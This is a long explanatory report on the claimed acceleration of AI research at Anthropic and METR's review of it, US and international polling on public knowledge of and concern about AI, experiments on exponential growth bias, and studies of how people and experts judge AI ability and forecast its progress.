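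In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga (2026) reported that the company had lowered its confidence in that assessment because its most concrete tests were saturating. Brinsa (2026) reported in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still considered an overall speed-up of more than twofold plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

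METR found that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought that they had plausibly already crossed the threshold. Anthropic was still more cautious in September, when it estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5. By early November, Anthropic had stated in its filing for the share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra interprets METR's findings to mean that Anthropic has already met it.

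The true figure could easily be on either side of the threshold of 2, which falls near the middle of METR's estimated range of 1.3 to 3. METR also compared recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, whereas the policy refers to the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. If Anthropic was unusually slow in METR's baseline period, a doubling from that rate could still fall short of the policy's standard. Anthropic may also want to look fast because it is about to sell shares, but its twofold safety threshold gives it a reason to report a lower figure.

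Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees the policy, replied on the day METR published. He wrote that many of its conclusions matched his own, though it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the research. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) carries his full statement. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the exact causes would show other developers how to speed up and so increase the risks that worry METR. The argument is reasonable, but it means that outsiders are least able to test the claim with the largest consequences, which is how much of the speed-up comes from AI. He promised a report within weeks with Anthropic's own analysis of its pace and where it stands relative to the threshold.

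### A speed-up that OpenAI may have had first

*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, written under a pseudonym on the forum LessWrong, proposes a simpler cause for Anthropic's acceleration. The slope of the public ECI trend roughly doubled in 2024, around the time reasoning models arrived. Almost all of that change came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models showed no such change then, but their scores on the ordinary ECI began rising about twice as fast in late 2025. Each company has therefore sped up once, by a similar factor. If large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning explains OpenAI's speed-up, it could explain Anthropic's too, with AI-assisted research playing a much smaller part.

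This account fits METR's finding on compute, because a company can move compute from pre-training to reinforcement learning without making the total grow any faster. It also fits METR's view that causes other than AI mattered a great deal in late 2025. It is harder to reconcile with METR's claim that AI accounts for most of the acceleration today, but the evidence for that claim is among the material that Anthropic removed. Forecasting AI Futures had suggested that Anthropic might be inflating its index scores by training towards its own internal tests, but the slope also changes on the public index, which those tests alone can't explain.

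In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam looked for the effect at another company, OpenAI, and read the results on its real research tasks as flat. Those tasks are closer to the messy work that AECI leaves out, so his reading is consistent with a speed-up limited to problems that software can check. It is little evidence about Anthropic's internal models, which he had no way to test.

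The explanations imply different scores for 2027. If Anthropic's faster progress is a delayed gain from reasoning training, its scores should stay on a straight line at the new slope, as OpenAI's did after 2024. If AI is speeding up AI research, the slope should rise again, provided that AI's help grows faster than the difficulty of new discoveries. One year of scores since October 2025 is too little to tell whether the slope rose once or is still rising.

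## Polls on what the public knows, uses and worries about

Even a specialist like Ryan Greenblatt underestimated how much Anthropic's progress would speed up this year, and most adults follow AI far less closely than he does. Pollsters can measure how far behind the public is only by asking questions that have right answers, but most AI polls cover what people have heard, what they use and how they feel.

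### A quiz on how chatbots work

In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute, a think tank, and the polling firm Tavern Research asked 2,301 US adults several factual questions about AI. The margin of error was 3.2 percentage points. The two organizations published the full data, and *How do people think AI works?* (2026) gives an independent analysis.

| Question | Right answer | Share who chose it | Most popular wrong answer |
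|---|---|---|---|
| What do chatbots do? | Write and answer questions with text | 86% | Play video games, or control robots (5% each) |
| How does AI learn to write? | By reading huge amounts of text | 39% | Programmers wrote rules for it (33%) |
| What is AI doing when it answers you? | Guessing which words come next | 28% | Looking up the answer in a database (45%) |
| What is an AI "hallucination"? | The AI makes something up | 51% | The AI creates images in its mind (21%) |

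Nearly everyone knew what a chatbot is for, but few knew how it produces an answer. Only 28% got that question right, and random guessing among its four options would have given 25%. The mistakes were not random, though, because nearly half the sample thought a chatbot looks up its answers in a database. Someone who believes that has reason to trust the answers as much as the database itself. The belief is a little less wrong than it used to be, because many chatbots now search the web before they reply, but the model still composes the text. Careless answering may explain some of the rarest choices, such as the 6% who said a human writes each reply.

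None of these questions directly tests whether people know what AI can do. Someone who knows that a chatbot guesses words might conclude that it can't handle a long calculation, and so underrate it more than someone who thinks it uses a database. "Guessing words" is also an incomplete answer for reasoning models, which get extra training. The hallucination question comes closest to testing knowledge of AI's abilities, since it concerns a weakness that users need to know about. But it partly tests vocabulary, because people may have noticed that chatbots invent facts but not learned the word for it.

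### What people say they know

People rate their own understanding of AI more highly than the quiz results suggest. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly collection of data on AI, includes a spring 2025 survey by the polling company Ipsos of 23,216 adults in 30 countries. In that survey, 68% agreed that they had a good understanding of what AI is, but only 53% said they knew which products and services use it. The difference between the 68% and the quiz scores doesn't measure overconfidence, because Ipsos gives a global average and the quiz covered one country. People can also have a general understanding of what AI is without knowing how it generates text.

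Some people can't tell whether they have used AI. In a February 2026 survey of 5,119 US adults, 10% were not sure whether they had ever read an AI summary at the top of search results, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). Pew's *What do Americans think AI is?* (2026) reports that 36% of respondents to the same survey thought they interacted with AI at least several times a day. Stanford HAI points out that such answers may miss AI inside other products, like navigation apps and recommendations.

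Awareness of AI has grown. The share of US adults who told Pew they had heard "a lot" about AI rose from 26% in 2022 to 47% in 2025 and 48% in 2026. Pew dropped a short introduction from the question in 2026. The share who had heard a lot about chatbots rose from 28% in August 2024 to 44% in February 2026.

These answers are a loose measure even of awareness. For *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed about 1,300 adults in February–March 2026 and again in June–July, and 93% of the first group took part both times. The share who said they had heard at least a moderate amount about AI barely changed, from 78% to 76%. But the correlation between people's first and second answers was only 0.56, so many gave a different answer four months later. The answers also don't show whether what people had heard was accurate.

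### Use of AI and accurate beliefs

In February 2026, 49% of US adults told Pew that they use chatbots, and 24% said they use them every day. In 2024 the first figure was 33%, but that survey asked whether people had ever used a chatbot, which counts those who tried one once and stopped. The 2026 survey asked whether they ever use one, so regular use may have grown by more than 16 points.

Surveys count many more users when they ask broader questions. In Annenberg's summer survey, 79% of respondents had used or interacted with some form of AI in the past month, down from 84% in the spring. The share who used AI almost every day fell from 22% to 16%. The summer holidays might explain some of the drop, but it is still a reason not to assume that use rises with every poll.

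People who use AI do not clearly have more accurate beliefs about it. In the Searchlight quiz, frequent users were more likely to know that AI learns from huge amounts of text. But only 27% of regular users knew what a chatbot does when it answers, about the same as in the whole sample, and 44% thought it uses a database. Slightly more non-users than users knew what a hallucination is (52% against 49%), but with groups of this size the difference could easily be due to chance.

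People who use AI heavily tend to view its overall effect more favourably than people who don't use it. Annenberg asked what effect AI would have on the United States over the next ten years. Among people who had not used AI in the past month, 9% expected a positive effect and 54% a negative one. Heavy users were evenly split, with 29% expecting a positive effect and 29% a negative one. On employment, however, the groups hardly differed, with 58% of non-users and 57% of heavy users expecting a negative effect. The survey can't show whether using AI makes people more hopeful or hopeful people use it more.

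### Which AI people have in mind

It is plausible that people judge AI by older or free versions, but the evidence is mostly observations like Willison's about ChatGPT's outdated voice mode. Pew asked about brands and found that 44% of adults use ChatGPT, 24% Gemini and 6% Claude. A brand name covers very different systems, so the 44% includes both people who chat with the voice mode and people who pay for the strongest model.

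AI search summaries may shape more people's impressions of AI than chatbots do. In the same survey, 60% said they read these summaries, compared with 49% who use chatbots. Readers see AI write a short paragraph, from which they can learn little about whether it could work on a programming job for an hour.

Even people with access to the newest model may not use it for anything that shows what it can do. YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026) asked 1,082 people in April which tasks they had used AI for. The most common was looking up the answer to a question, at 60%, while 29% had used AI for work-related tasks and 24% to draft or proofread something. If an old model and a new one both answer a simple question correctly, the user can't tell them apart. To measure this effect, a poll would have to record which version each person uses and ask what they think AI can do.

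### Pew's survey of the public and AI experts

The best-known comparison of public and expert views comes from two surveys Pew Research Center conducted in 2024, one of 5,410 US adults and the other of 1,013 AI experts. The experts all lived in the United States, had written for or presented at AI conferences in 2023 or 2024, and said their work related to AI. Pew's *Public and expert predictions for AI's next 20 years* reports what each group expected.

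| Expectation for the next 20 years | Public | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Positive effect on the United States | 17% | 56% |
| Negative effect on the United States | 35% | 15% |
| Positive effect on how people do their jobs | 23% | 73% |
| Positive effect on the economy | 21% | 69% |
| Positive effect on medical care | 44% | 84% |
| Positive effect on elections | 9% | 11% |
| Fewer jobs overall | 64% | 39% |
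| Fewer jobs for truck drivers | 33% | 62% |

The 39-point difference in the first row measures optimism, not understanding. Nobody will know until the 2040s whether AI's effect on the country was positive, and people may still disagree then about what counts as positive. Someone who expects AI to become extremely capable might answer "negative" for that reason.

Disagreement among the experts also makes it hard to treat optimism as a sign of knowledge. Among them, 63% of men but only 36% of women expected a positive effect. Differences in knowledge are unlikely to explain such a wide gap, since all of these people work on AI. People who expected AI to do harm may also have been less likely to choose a career in it.

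The public seems to expect less of AI than experts do for some abilities and more for others. The public expected fewer job losses among truck drivers than the experts did, which may mean it underrates self-driving vehicles. But 40% of the public thought AI would be able to think on its own within 20 years, while 48% of experts called this unlikely. The two groups may not have meant the same thing by "think".

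### The mistaken comparison of 10% with 56%

Some press accounts of the 2026 AI Index make the gap between experts and the public look larger than Pew found, by comparing answers to different questions. *Stanford report highlights growing disconnect between AI insiders and everyone else*, daily.dev's summary of a TechCrunch article, compares the 56% of experts who expect a positive effect with the 10% of Americans who are "more excited than concerned".

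These are answers to different questions. The experts predicted AI's effect on the country over 20 years, and their figure includes those who answered "somewhat positive". The 10% comes from a 2025 survey that asked people how the growing use of AI in daily life makes them feel. In that survey, 38% chose "equally concerned and excited", and someone who chose that answer could still expect AI to do more good than harm.

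The like-for-like comparison is 17% against 56%, a gap of 39 points, which the mistake increases to 46. Changing only the question also changes Pew's results for the public. In 2024, 17% expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, but only 11% were more excited than concerned about it.

The summary also describes the gap as widening, but a single pair of surveys can't show that. In February 2026, Pew found that 16% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect and 40% a negative one, compared with 17% and 35% in 2024. But the newer question was about "society" instead of the United States, and the experts would also have to be surveyed again to tell whether the gap had changed.

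The AI Index misstates one of its own findings in its list of highlights, where Stanford HAI reports that experts expect generative AI to assist 80% of US work hours by 2030. The chapter gives 18% for experts and 10% for the public. A reader who saw only the highlights would think the gap between experts and the public was 70 percentage points, when it was 8.

### Concern since 2021

Concern about AI in the United States rose sharply between 2022 and 2023 and has hardly changed overall since. The table gives results from Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026). Each party's figures include independents who lean towards it.

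| Year | More excited than concerned | More concerned than excited | Democrats more concerned | Republicans more concerned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 18% | 37% | 31% | 45% |
| 2022 | 15% | 38% | 31% | 45% |
| 2023 | 10% | 52% | 46% | 59% |
| 2024 | 11% | 51% | 46% | 55% |
| 2025 | 10% | 50% | 51% | 50% |
| 2026 | 9% | 52% | 56% | 49% |

Pew worded its question slightly differently in 2021, asking about "artificial intelligence computer programs" and beginning with a short definition (Roser, 2026, *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*). This is unlikely to matter much for the trend, since the big jump came later.

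Ipsos found a similar jump outside the United States. According to Stanford HAI, the share of people who said AI products made them nervous rose from 39% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, then was 50% in 2024 and 52% in 2025, although the set of countries changed. The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 is the obvious explanation, but neither survey tested it.

Public concern about AI has not tracked its abilities. Concern stopped rising after 2023, even though test scores were improving faster than before, because a decrease among Republicans offset an increase among Democrats. Between 2023 and 2026, concern rose from 45% to 63% among liberal Democrats and fell by 14 points among conservative Republicans. Knowledge is an unlikely explanation, since it would have had to increase in one party and decrease in the other. Party politics is a more likely reason, particularly as candidates in the midterm elections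 were arguing about AI.

Worry about jobs has grown recently. The share of adults who expect AI to lead to fewer jobs over 20 years rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in June 2026, almost entirely because of Democrats. Among adults under 30, it rose from 61% to 73%, according to Mint's *73% of young Americans fear AI will mean fewer jobs*. Saad (2026), in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, reports that the share of workers who told Gallup they worry technology could make their own jobs obsolete rose seven points in a year, to 27%. The public is now further from the 39% of experts who expected fewer jobs in 2024, but it isn't necessarily more wrong, because the experts may have since changed their minds or may have been mistaken.

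Public opinion can also change quickly on one aspect of AI but not on others. Between Annenberg's two surveys in 2026, opposition to new data centres in people's own areas rose from 49% to 61%. Over the same four months, the share who expected AI to have a negative effect on the country went from 42% to 39%, a change well within the margin of error.

### The polls of autumn 2026

Pew's June survey came before AI executives publicly called for a slowdown, so it can't show how people reacted. Several polls since then have found widespread worry. In an October AP-NORC poll, 64% of US adults thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it was too slow, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). In February, 63% had told Pew that AI was advancing too quickly.

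The two results are almost identical, but they can't show how opinion changed between the polls, because Pew recorded 16% as "not sure" and AP-NORC had almost nobody outside its three answers. Excluding the unsure group would raise Pew's share to 75%, which would imply that concern fell by October, whereas including it implies no change.

The effect of wording is even clearer in Roser's comparison of five surveys, which all recruited people at random instead of letting volunteers sign up. Four of them are below.

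| Survey (2026) | Question | Negative | Positive | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, June | More concerned or excited about AI in daily life | 52% | 9% | 39% |
| Annenberg, June–July | Effect on the United States over 10 years | 39% | 18% | 43% |
| Quinnipiac, March | More harm or more good | 55% | 34% | 11% |
| Ipsos, October | Bad or good for society | 57% | 42% | 1% |

More people were negative than positive in every survey, as Roser stresses, but the positive share ranged from 9% to 42%, mostly because some questions offered a middle answer. Comparing these figures with the 56% of experts who were positive in Pew's survey gives a gap of 14 to 47 points, depending on the survey of the public used.

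Questions about extreme risks vary just as much. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported in September that 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Two weeks later, 33% told Ipsos that there was a "high risk" of human extinction from AI, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. Neither poll asked for a probability, and the answers are compatible because people can worry about an outcome they consider unlikely.

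In the Ipsos poll, 57% said AI was bad for society, but 50% said it was good for them personally. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a September poll of 2,051 adults, found that most wanted AI development to slow down but very few wanted it to stop.

YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) suggests that concern may have risen since June. In that September poll, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. But YouGov's respondents are volunteers, and the next survey in Pew's series will be a better test of whether the plateau since 2023 has ended.

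### How little is known about trends in knowledge

The repeated Pew, Gallup and Ipsos questions described here track what people have heard about AI, how often they use it and how they feel about it. None of them tests knowledge with a question that has a right answer. The closest is Ipsos's question about whether people have a good understanding of AI. Agreement rose only from 64% in 2022 to 68% in 2025. Because people were rating themselves, this could mean that their understanding kept pace with AI or that they didn't notice how much AI had changed.

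Repeating the Searchlight quiz would mainly show whether people are learning how chatbots work. Knowledge of what AI can do is harder to track because the right answers change. If a poll asked whether any AI system could solve most of the problems in FrontierMath Tier 4, the right answer would have been no in July 2025 and yes by September 2026. A person who answered no both times would have been wrong the second time.

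## Experiments on how people judge growth and AI ability

People who give outdated answers about AI may have missed the news. Several writers suspect a deeper cause, which is that people can't intuitively grasp exponential growth, so the public is missing AI progress the way it missed the early spread of the coronavirus. Psychologists have studied errors about growth for fifty years. Newer experiments directly study how people judge AI, and some find that people expect too much of it.

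### The comparison with early 2020

In his 2001 essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil argued that people hold an "intuitive linear" view of progress, while technology grows exponentially, at a rate that itself increases. Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at Anthropic, applied the idea to AI in *Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again* (2025). He recalled that politicians and journalists kept treating a pandemic as a remote possibility after the trend had made it obvious, and he thought commentators on AI were making the same mistake.

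A third version, *Something big is happening in AI* (Shumer, 2026), went viral in February 2026. Shumer, who runs an AI start-up, asked readers to think back to February 2020, when anyone stockpiling toilet paper seemed eccentric, and wrote that "the gap between public perception and current reality is now enormous". He mainly attributes the gap to outdated experience of AI rather than a poor sense of growth. Most people, he says, use free versions that are more than a year behind the paid ones, or remember a chatbot they tried in 2023 or early 2024. Even someone with a perfect intuition for exponentials would misjudge current AI if they started from an old product.

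Chilson and Frazier (2026) replied to Shumer in *Something big is happening in AI, but that's the only thing*. They agreed that AI can complete long and complex tasks at record speed, but called his tone and his other conclusions irresponsible.

A more general reply is that growth of this kind never lasts. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* discusses the slogan "all exponentials eventually become sigmoids", meaning S-shaped curves that start exponentially and then flatten. The coronavirus comparison invites this reply because an epidemic slows down when it runs out of people to infect. The post accepts the slogan, though its title warns against taking comfort from it. The slogan is no help in predicting when growth will slow. Anyone who said in early March 2020 that the epidemic would level off was correct, but that prediction would not have prepared them for how much it would grow by April.

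Writers who start from real data can also overinterpret it. Schrittwieser extrapolated from METR's time horizons to predict that models would work on their own for an eight-hour day by mid-2026. In a note METR (2026) published in January, one of the time-horizon paper's main authors warned that many people overstate the precision of the measurements or mistake a time horizon for how long an AI can work alone.

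### How people extend a growing series

Exponential growth bias is the tendency to underestimate a quantity that grows by a constant percentage. Wagenaar and Sagaria demonstrated it in 1975. They showed people a yearly series ending in 1974 (3, 7, 20, 55, 148) and asked for the value in 1979. The numbers are powers of e (about 2.72), so continuing the series gives e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Ninety per cent of participants gave answers less than half that size.

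*Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*, a 1978 paper by Wagenaar and Han Timmers, describes the typical answer with a simple formula. If a series grows by a factor of e^b at each step, people continue it by a factor of αe^(βb), where α is 1 or a little more and β is usually below 0.2. In the 1975 series, b is 1. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, a person multiplies by 1.22 each year instead of 2.72. Starting from 148, they arrive at about 400 after five years, which is less than 2% of the value the series would reach.

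Calling this an error assumes that the growth continues. A participant who expected it to level off would have had a sensible reason to give a low answer. This explanation is less plausible when the question states the growth rate. In *Intuition and exponential growth*, participants estimated the spread of a disease from either a daily growth rate or the equivalent doubling time. The correct answers below are for 974 cases growing for 30 days.

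| Question | Correct answer | Median guess from a growth rate | Median guess from a doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow growth (9% a day, or doubling every 8 days) | about 13,000 | 5,000 | 15,000 |
| Fast growth (26% a day, or doubling every 3 days) | about 1 million | 15,000 | 256,000 |
| Cases avoided by slowing from fast to slow | about 985,000 | 8,600 | 82,000 |

At 26% a day, 974 cases grow to 1,227 after one day and about 999,000 after thirty (974 × 1.26³⁰). Adding 26% of the original number each day, about 253 cases, gives only 8,600. The median guess of 15,000 is far closer to this straight-line answer than to the correct one, and is too low by a factor of 67. Among people who saw the doubling time, the median was too low by a factor of four. METR and Epoch AI often report AI trends as doubling times, so their readers get the more helpful form.

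Errors were most common in the last row of the table, on the effect of changing the growth rate. There, 94% of the growth-rate group and 87% of the doubling-time group erred in the biased direction. *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases* similarly reports that most participants gave an answer smaller than the difference between their own estimates for fast and slow growth. Disputes about acceleration in AI require the same judgment, since they depend on how much difference a shorter doubling time makes.

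Exponential growth bias also seems to affect decisions about money. In *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance*, Stango and Zinman (2009) used surveys that asked Americans to estimate the total cost of repaying a $1,000 purchase in 12 monthly instalments, and then the interest rate this implied. Someone who expects to repay $1,200 might say 20%, but the true annual rate is about 35% because the borrower owes less after every payment. Households with more bias borrowed more and saved less, even after the analysis allowed for many other differences. In *Exponential-Growth Bias and Lifecycle Consumption*, Levy and Tasoff (2015) found that households with more bias also had lower net worth.

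People rarely know that they have the bias. *Exponential-growth bias and overconfidence* (Levy and Tasoff, 2017) reports a laboratory experiment in which participants were overconfident both in their answers about exponential growth and in their ability to work the answers out with a spreadsheet. Someone who is sure of a low forecast has little reason to look for a chart that might correct it.

### Instructions, steps and logarithmic charts

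The pandemic let researchers test the bias on a subject people cared about. Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020) ran three online studies with American participants in the second half of March 2020, reported in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*.

In the first study, people guessed the number of US cases on each of the previous five days. Their guesses formed a nearly straight line, too high for the first three days and too low for the last two. On average, they underestimated the growth by 45.7%. Because the guesses were about the past, an expectation that the epidemic would level off can't explain them. Conservatives underestimated the growth more than liberals did, which Lammers and colleagues link to President Trump's early remarks playing down the virus.

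In the second study, half the participants first read three sentences explaining that the virus spreads faster each day and that cases double every three days. Their guesses followed the real curve more closely, and they supported social distancing more. But the sentences gave the doubling time, so some people may have used that number without understanding growth any better.

The third study dealt with this by giving everyone the current number of cases and the three-day doubling time. One group directly estimated the number of cases 15 days later. The other group made four intermediate estimates, three days apart, before the final one. Fifteen days contain five doublings, which multiply the number by 32. The step-by-step group's final estimates were 173% higher than the other group's, and this group also supported distancing and a lockdown more strongly.

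Earlier attempts to correct the bias had mostly failed. Lammers and colleagues suggest that people learned more easily this time because the threat was personal and constantly in the news. *Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti-Corona Measures* adapted their approach for students in Germany and also reported less bias and more approval of the measures.

Changing a chart's scale can also improve forecasts. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, 122 participants each made forecasts from 20 charts of an epidemic. They underestimated most when the chart had an ordinary linear scale and showed an epidemic that was already well advanced. With a logarithmic scale, some of their forecasts came near the right value, probably because they only had to extend a straight line. In *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022)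 found that 521 participants extended linear trends precisely and with little bias. However, a person may read the right number off a straight line without understanding how large it is.

Another option is to present growth as its inverse, a decreasing series. In *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, Timmers and Wagenaar found that people made much smaller errors when the series decreased, although only about a quarter of those who saw numbers gave the statistically correct answer. An AI version might show the falling amount of compute needed for a fixed level of performance.

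### From epidemics to AI

None of these growth experiments used data about AI, and whether the bias carries over depends on what information people have. The participants were given a series or a growth rate in a familiar unit, such as cases, and only had to extend it. Most people never see a chart of AI ability. They come across one product at a time, often months apart, and have no everyday unit for comparing them, so they can misjudge AI's current ability before they even try to predict its growth.

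The two errors would produce different survey answers. Suppose a model has a time horizon of ten minutes and horizons grow sevenfold a year, reaching about eight hours after two years. A person who knows today's figure but has the typical bias found in the 1975 experiment would multiply it by 7^0.2, or about 1.5, each year and expect 22 minutes after two years. Their estimate is correct for today but too low by a factor of 22 for two years from now. A second person understands growth perfectly but starts from last year's model, so their estimates are too low by a factor of seven both for today and for two years from now. Researchers could distinguish these people by asking about present as well as future ability, but not by asking about the future alone.

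An experiment could test for the bias in judgments about AI by randomly assigning people to see METR's series on a linear chart, on a logarithmic chart, as a doubling time or not at all. Everyone would then forecast the figure six months ahead, and the researchers would score the forecasts against the actual figure. Some participants should also read the case that the trend will level off. Otherwise, higher forecasts might show only that people believe charts, whether or not the trend continues.

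Growth bias can't explain why the public sometimes expects more of AI than experts do, as in Pew's question about whether AI will think on its own. Correcting the bias might have less predictable effects than it did in the pandemic. Almost everyone agrees that more infections are bad, but people who come to expect faster AI progress could become more hopeful or more worried.

### Generalising from a single answer

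People usually judge AI from a few answers they have seen rather than from a trend. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how people form these judgments. Participants rated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how the same model had answered a different question and could revise their rating. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgments on questions from 79 kinds of task, including law, mathematics and logic puzzles.

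For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their rating. A small language model could partly predict when they would. It predicted a 46% chance of a revision after a wrong answer and a 32% chance after a right one. People infer little about harder questions from a right answer to an easy one, but a wrong answer makes them doubt the rest. This is a sensible way to judge a person, who usually can't do advanced work without the basics, but language models can. Llama-2 70B, one of the models tested, calculated an economic quantity correctly and then failed at basic arithmetic.

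This pattern can lead users to underestimate or overestimate a chatbot. A user who sees it make a silly mistake may wrongly assume it can't solve hard problems, while one who sees it solve a hard problem may trust it with easier ones that it gets wrong.

Vafa and colleagues then scored how well such beliefs matched the real abilities of eight models. If b is the believed chance of a right answer, and y is 1 when the model is right and 0 when it is wrong, each question scores

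yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b)

The weight α sets how much mistakes matter. A user hands a question to the model when b is at least α/(1 + α), so the threshold is 50% when α = 1 and 99% when α = 99. After rescaling, a perfect set of beliefs scores 1.

| Model | 50% threshold | 90% threshold | 99% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7 billion parameters) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 (70 billion parameters) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.381 |
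| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.382 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 scored best when mistakes did little harm and worst when they did great harm. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence, but the reversal is tiny. At the 99% threshold, the score roughly equals people's average doubt about the questions a model got wrong, which was 38–39% for all eight models. This is stronger evidence that people trusted every model too much on the questions it got wrong than of a special problem with the strongest one. The scores also rest on predicted beliefs about unnamed models, because participants never chose which questions to give GPT-4. People's habits may have changed since 2024 as they gained experience.

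### Prior opinions and AI-written text

In *A perceptual bias of AI Logical Argumentation Ability in Writing*, Cun, Ren and colleagues (2025) asked 129 people to rate the logic of two texts on the same topic, one written by a person and the other by AI. On average, ordinary readers rated the human text 0.64 points higher, and readers who had first received some instruction in logical reasoning rated it 0.32 points higher.

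Readers who preferred the AI text praised its clear reasoning and use of evidence, while those who preferred the human text said the AI text lacked both. Some readers praised the AI for citing studies that it had made up. Cun and colleagues conclude that people's existing views of AI influenced their ratings.

The design can't establish that prior opinions about AI affect the ratings. The researchers didn't say which text came from AI, but at least 90% of readers could tell. Opinions about AI also weren't assigned at random, so a taste for concise writing might lead someone to like both the text and AI in general. Randomly labelling the same text "AI" or "human" would separate the effect of the label from the effect of the writing. If prior opinion does affect the ratings, seeing a better model may change fewer minds than its developers expect.

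### Programmers who felt faster than they were

People who use AI for hours at work should have better information than survey participants. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which METR tested this. Sixteen experienced programmers listed real tasks in software projects they had worked on for five years on average. They predicted how long each task would take with and without AI, and a simulated coin toss then determined whether they could use AI for that task. They completed 246 tasks, averaging two hours each. When they could use AI, most chose the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

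| Judgment or result | Effect of AI on time | A task that takes 100 minutes without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economics experts | 39% less | 61 minutes |
| Forecast by 54 machine-learning experts | 38% less | 62 minutes |
| Programmers' forecast before the tasks | 24% less | 76 minutes |
| Programmers' estimate after the study | 20% less | 80 minutes |
| Measured result | 19% more | 119 minutes |

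The programmers were slower with AI but believed afterward that they had been faster. The experts, who stood to earn money for accurate forecasts, overestimated AI even more. The size of the measured slowdown is uncertain, with an interval from 2% to 39%, but even a 2% slowdown is far from a 20% reduction in time.

The programmers predicted fairly well which tasks would take longer, with a correlation of about 0.6 between predicted and actual times, so poor judgment of time in general doesn't explain the mistake. But they did each task only once, either with AI or without it, so they never saw how long the same task would have taken under the other condition. Some also said that the work took less effort with AI, which is easy to confuse with being faster. The programmers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent 9% of their time checking or cleaning up its output.

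Becker and colleagues caution against applying the slowdown to programming in general. The projects were old and averaged 1.1 million lines of code, and the participants already knew them well. AI could have sped up work on a new project considerably. Shumer claims he can leave AI alone for four hours and return to a finished app. His claim is about new projects, so the trial doesn't refute it, but the trial is a reason to want a measurement as well as his impression.

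METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported that AI now cut task times by 18% for the ten programmers who had returned from the first trial (interval: 38% cut to 9% increase) and by 4% for the 47 new recruits (interval: 15% cut to 9% increase). Both intervals include zero, so AI may have had no effect on task times in either group.

The true gains were probably larger, because programmers had become reluctant to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30–50% of participants said they were holding back tasks they didn't want to do unaided. Suppose a programmer has ten two-hour tasks, and AI halves the time for three of them and doesn't speed up the rest. AI then saves three hours out of twenty, or 15%. If the programmer keeps those three tasks out of the trial, the measured saving is zero. METR had also cut pay from $150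 to $50 an hour, which may have put off more people. Programmers who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long any one task had taken.

An outside reanalysis suggests that the programmers' expectations had some basis by late 2025. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated that AI sped up work by 6% overall and by 12% on tasks that programmers had expected it to shorten substantially.

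METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that the new data suggest recent models cause "material acceleration", but the full account calls the data very weak evidence for the size of the change. METR didn't publish a new comparison between how much faster programmers felt and how much faster they were, so this trial doesn't show whether they still overestimate AI's help. People who still quote the first trial's 19% slowdown are now probably underestimating it.

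## Public and expert forecasts compared

Experiments on growth and chatbots show how people can misjudge AI, but they don't measure what people expect it to do. To measure those expectations, researchers have to ask the public and specialists for the same numerical forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute has done this roughly monthly since June 2025 through the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), in surveys it calls waves.

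### Who is on the panel

By the end of the third wave, 339 experts had completed at least one survey. They were 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. Murphy and colleagues wanted people a policymaker would be likely to consult, so they invited highly cited authors, staff of well-funded AI companies and think tank researchers, among others.

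The experts who took part differed somewhat from those invited. Staff of the leading AI developers made up 18% of the invitees but only 8% of the participants. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement with a long-standing interest in the risks of AI, made up 14% of the invitees and 28% of the participants. Murphy and colleagues corrected for this by raking, which adjusts the weight of each person's answers until the sample matches a target on several characteristics at once. The correction hardly changed the main results.

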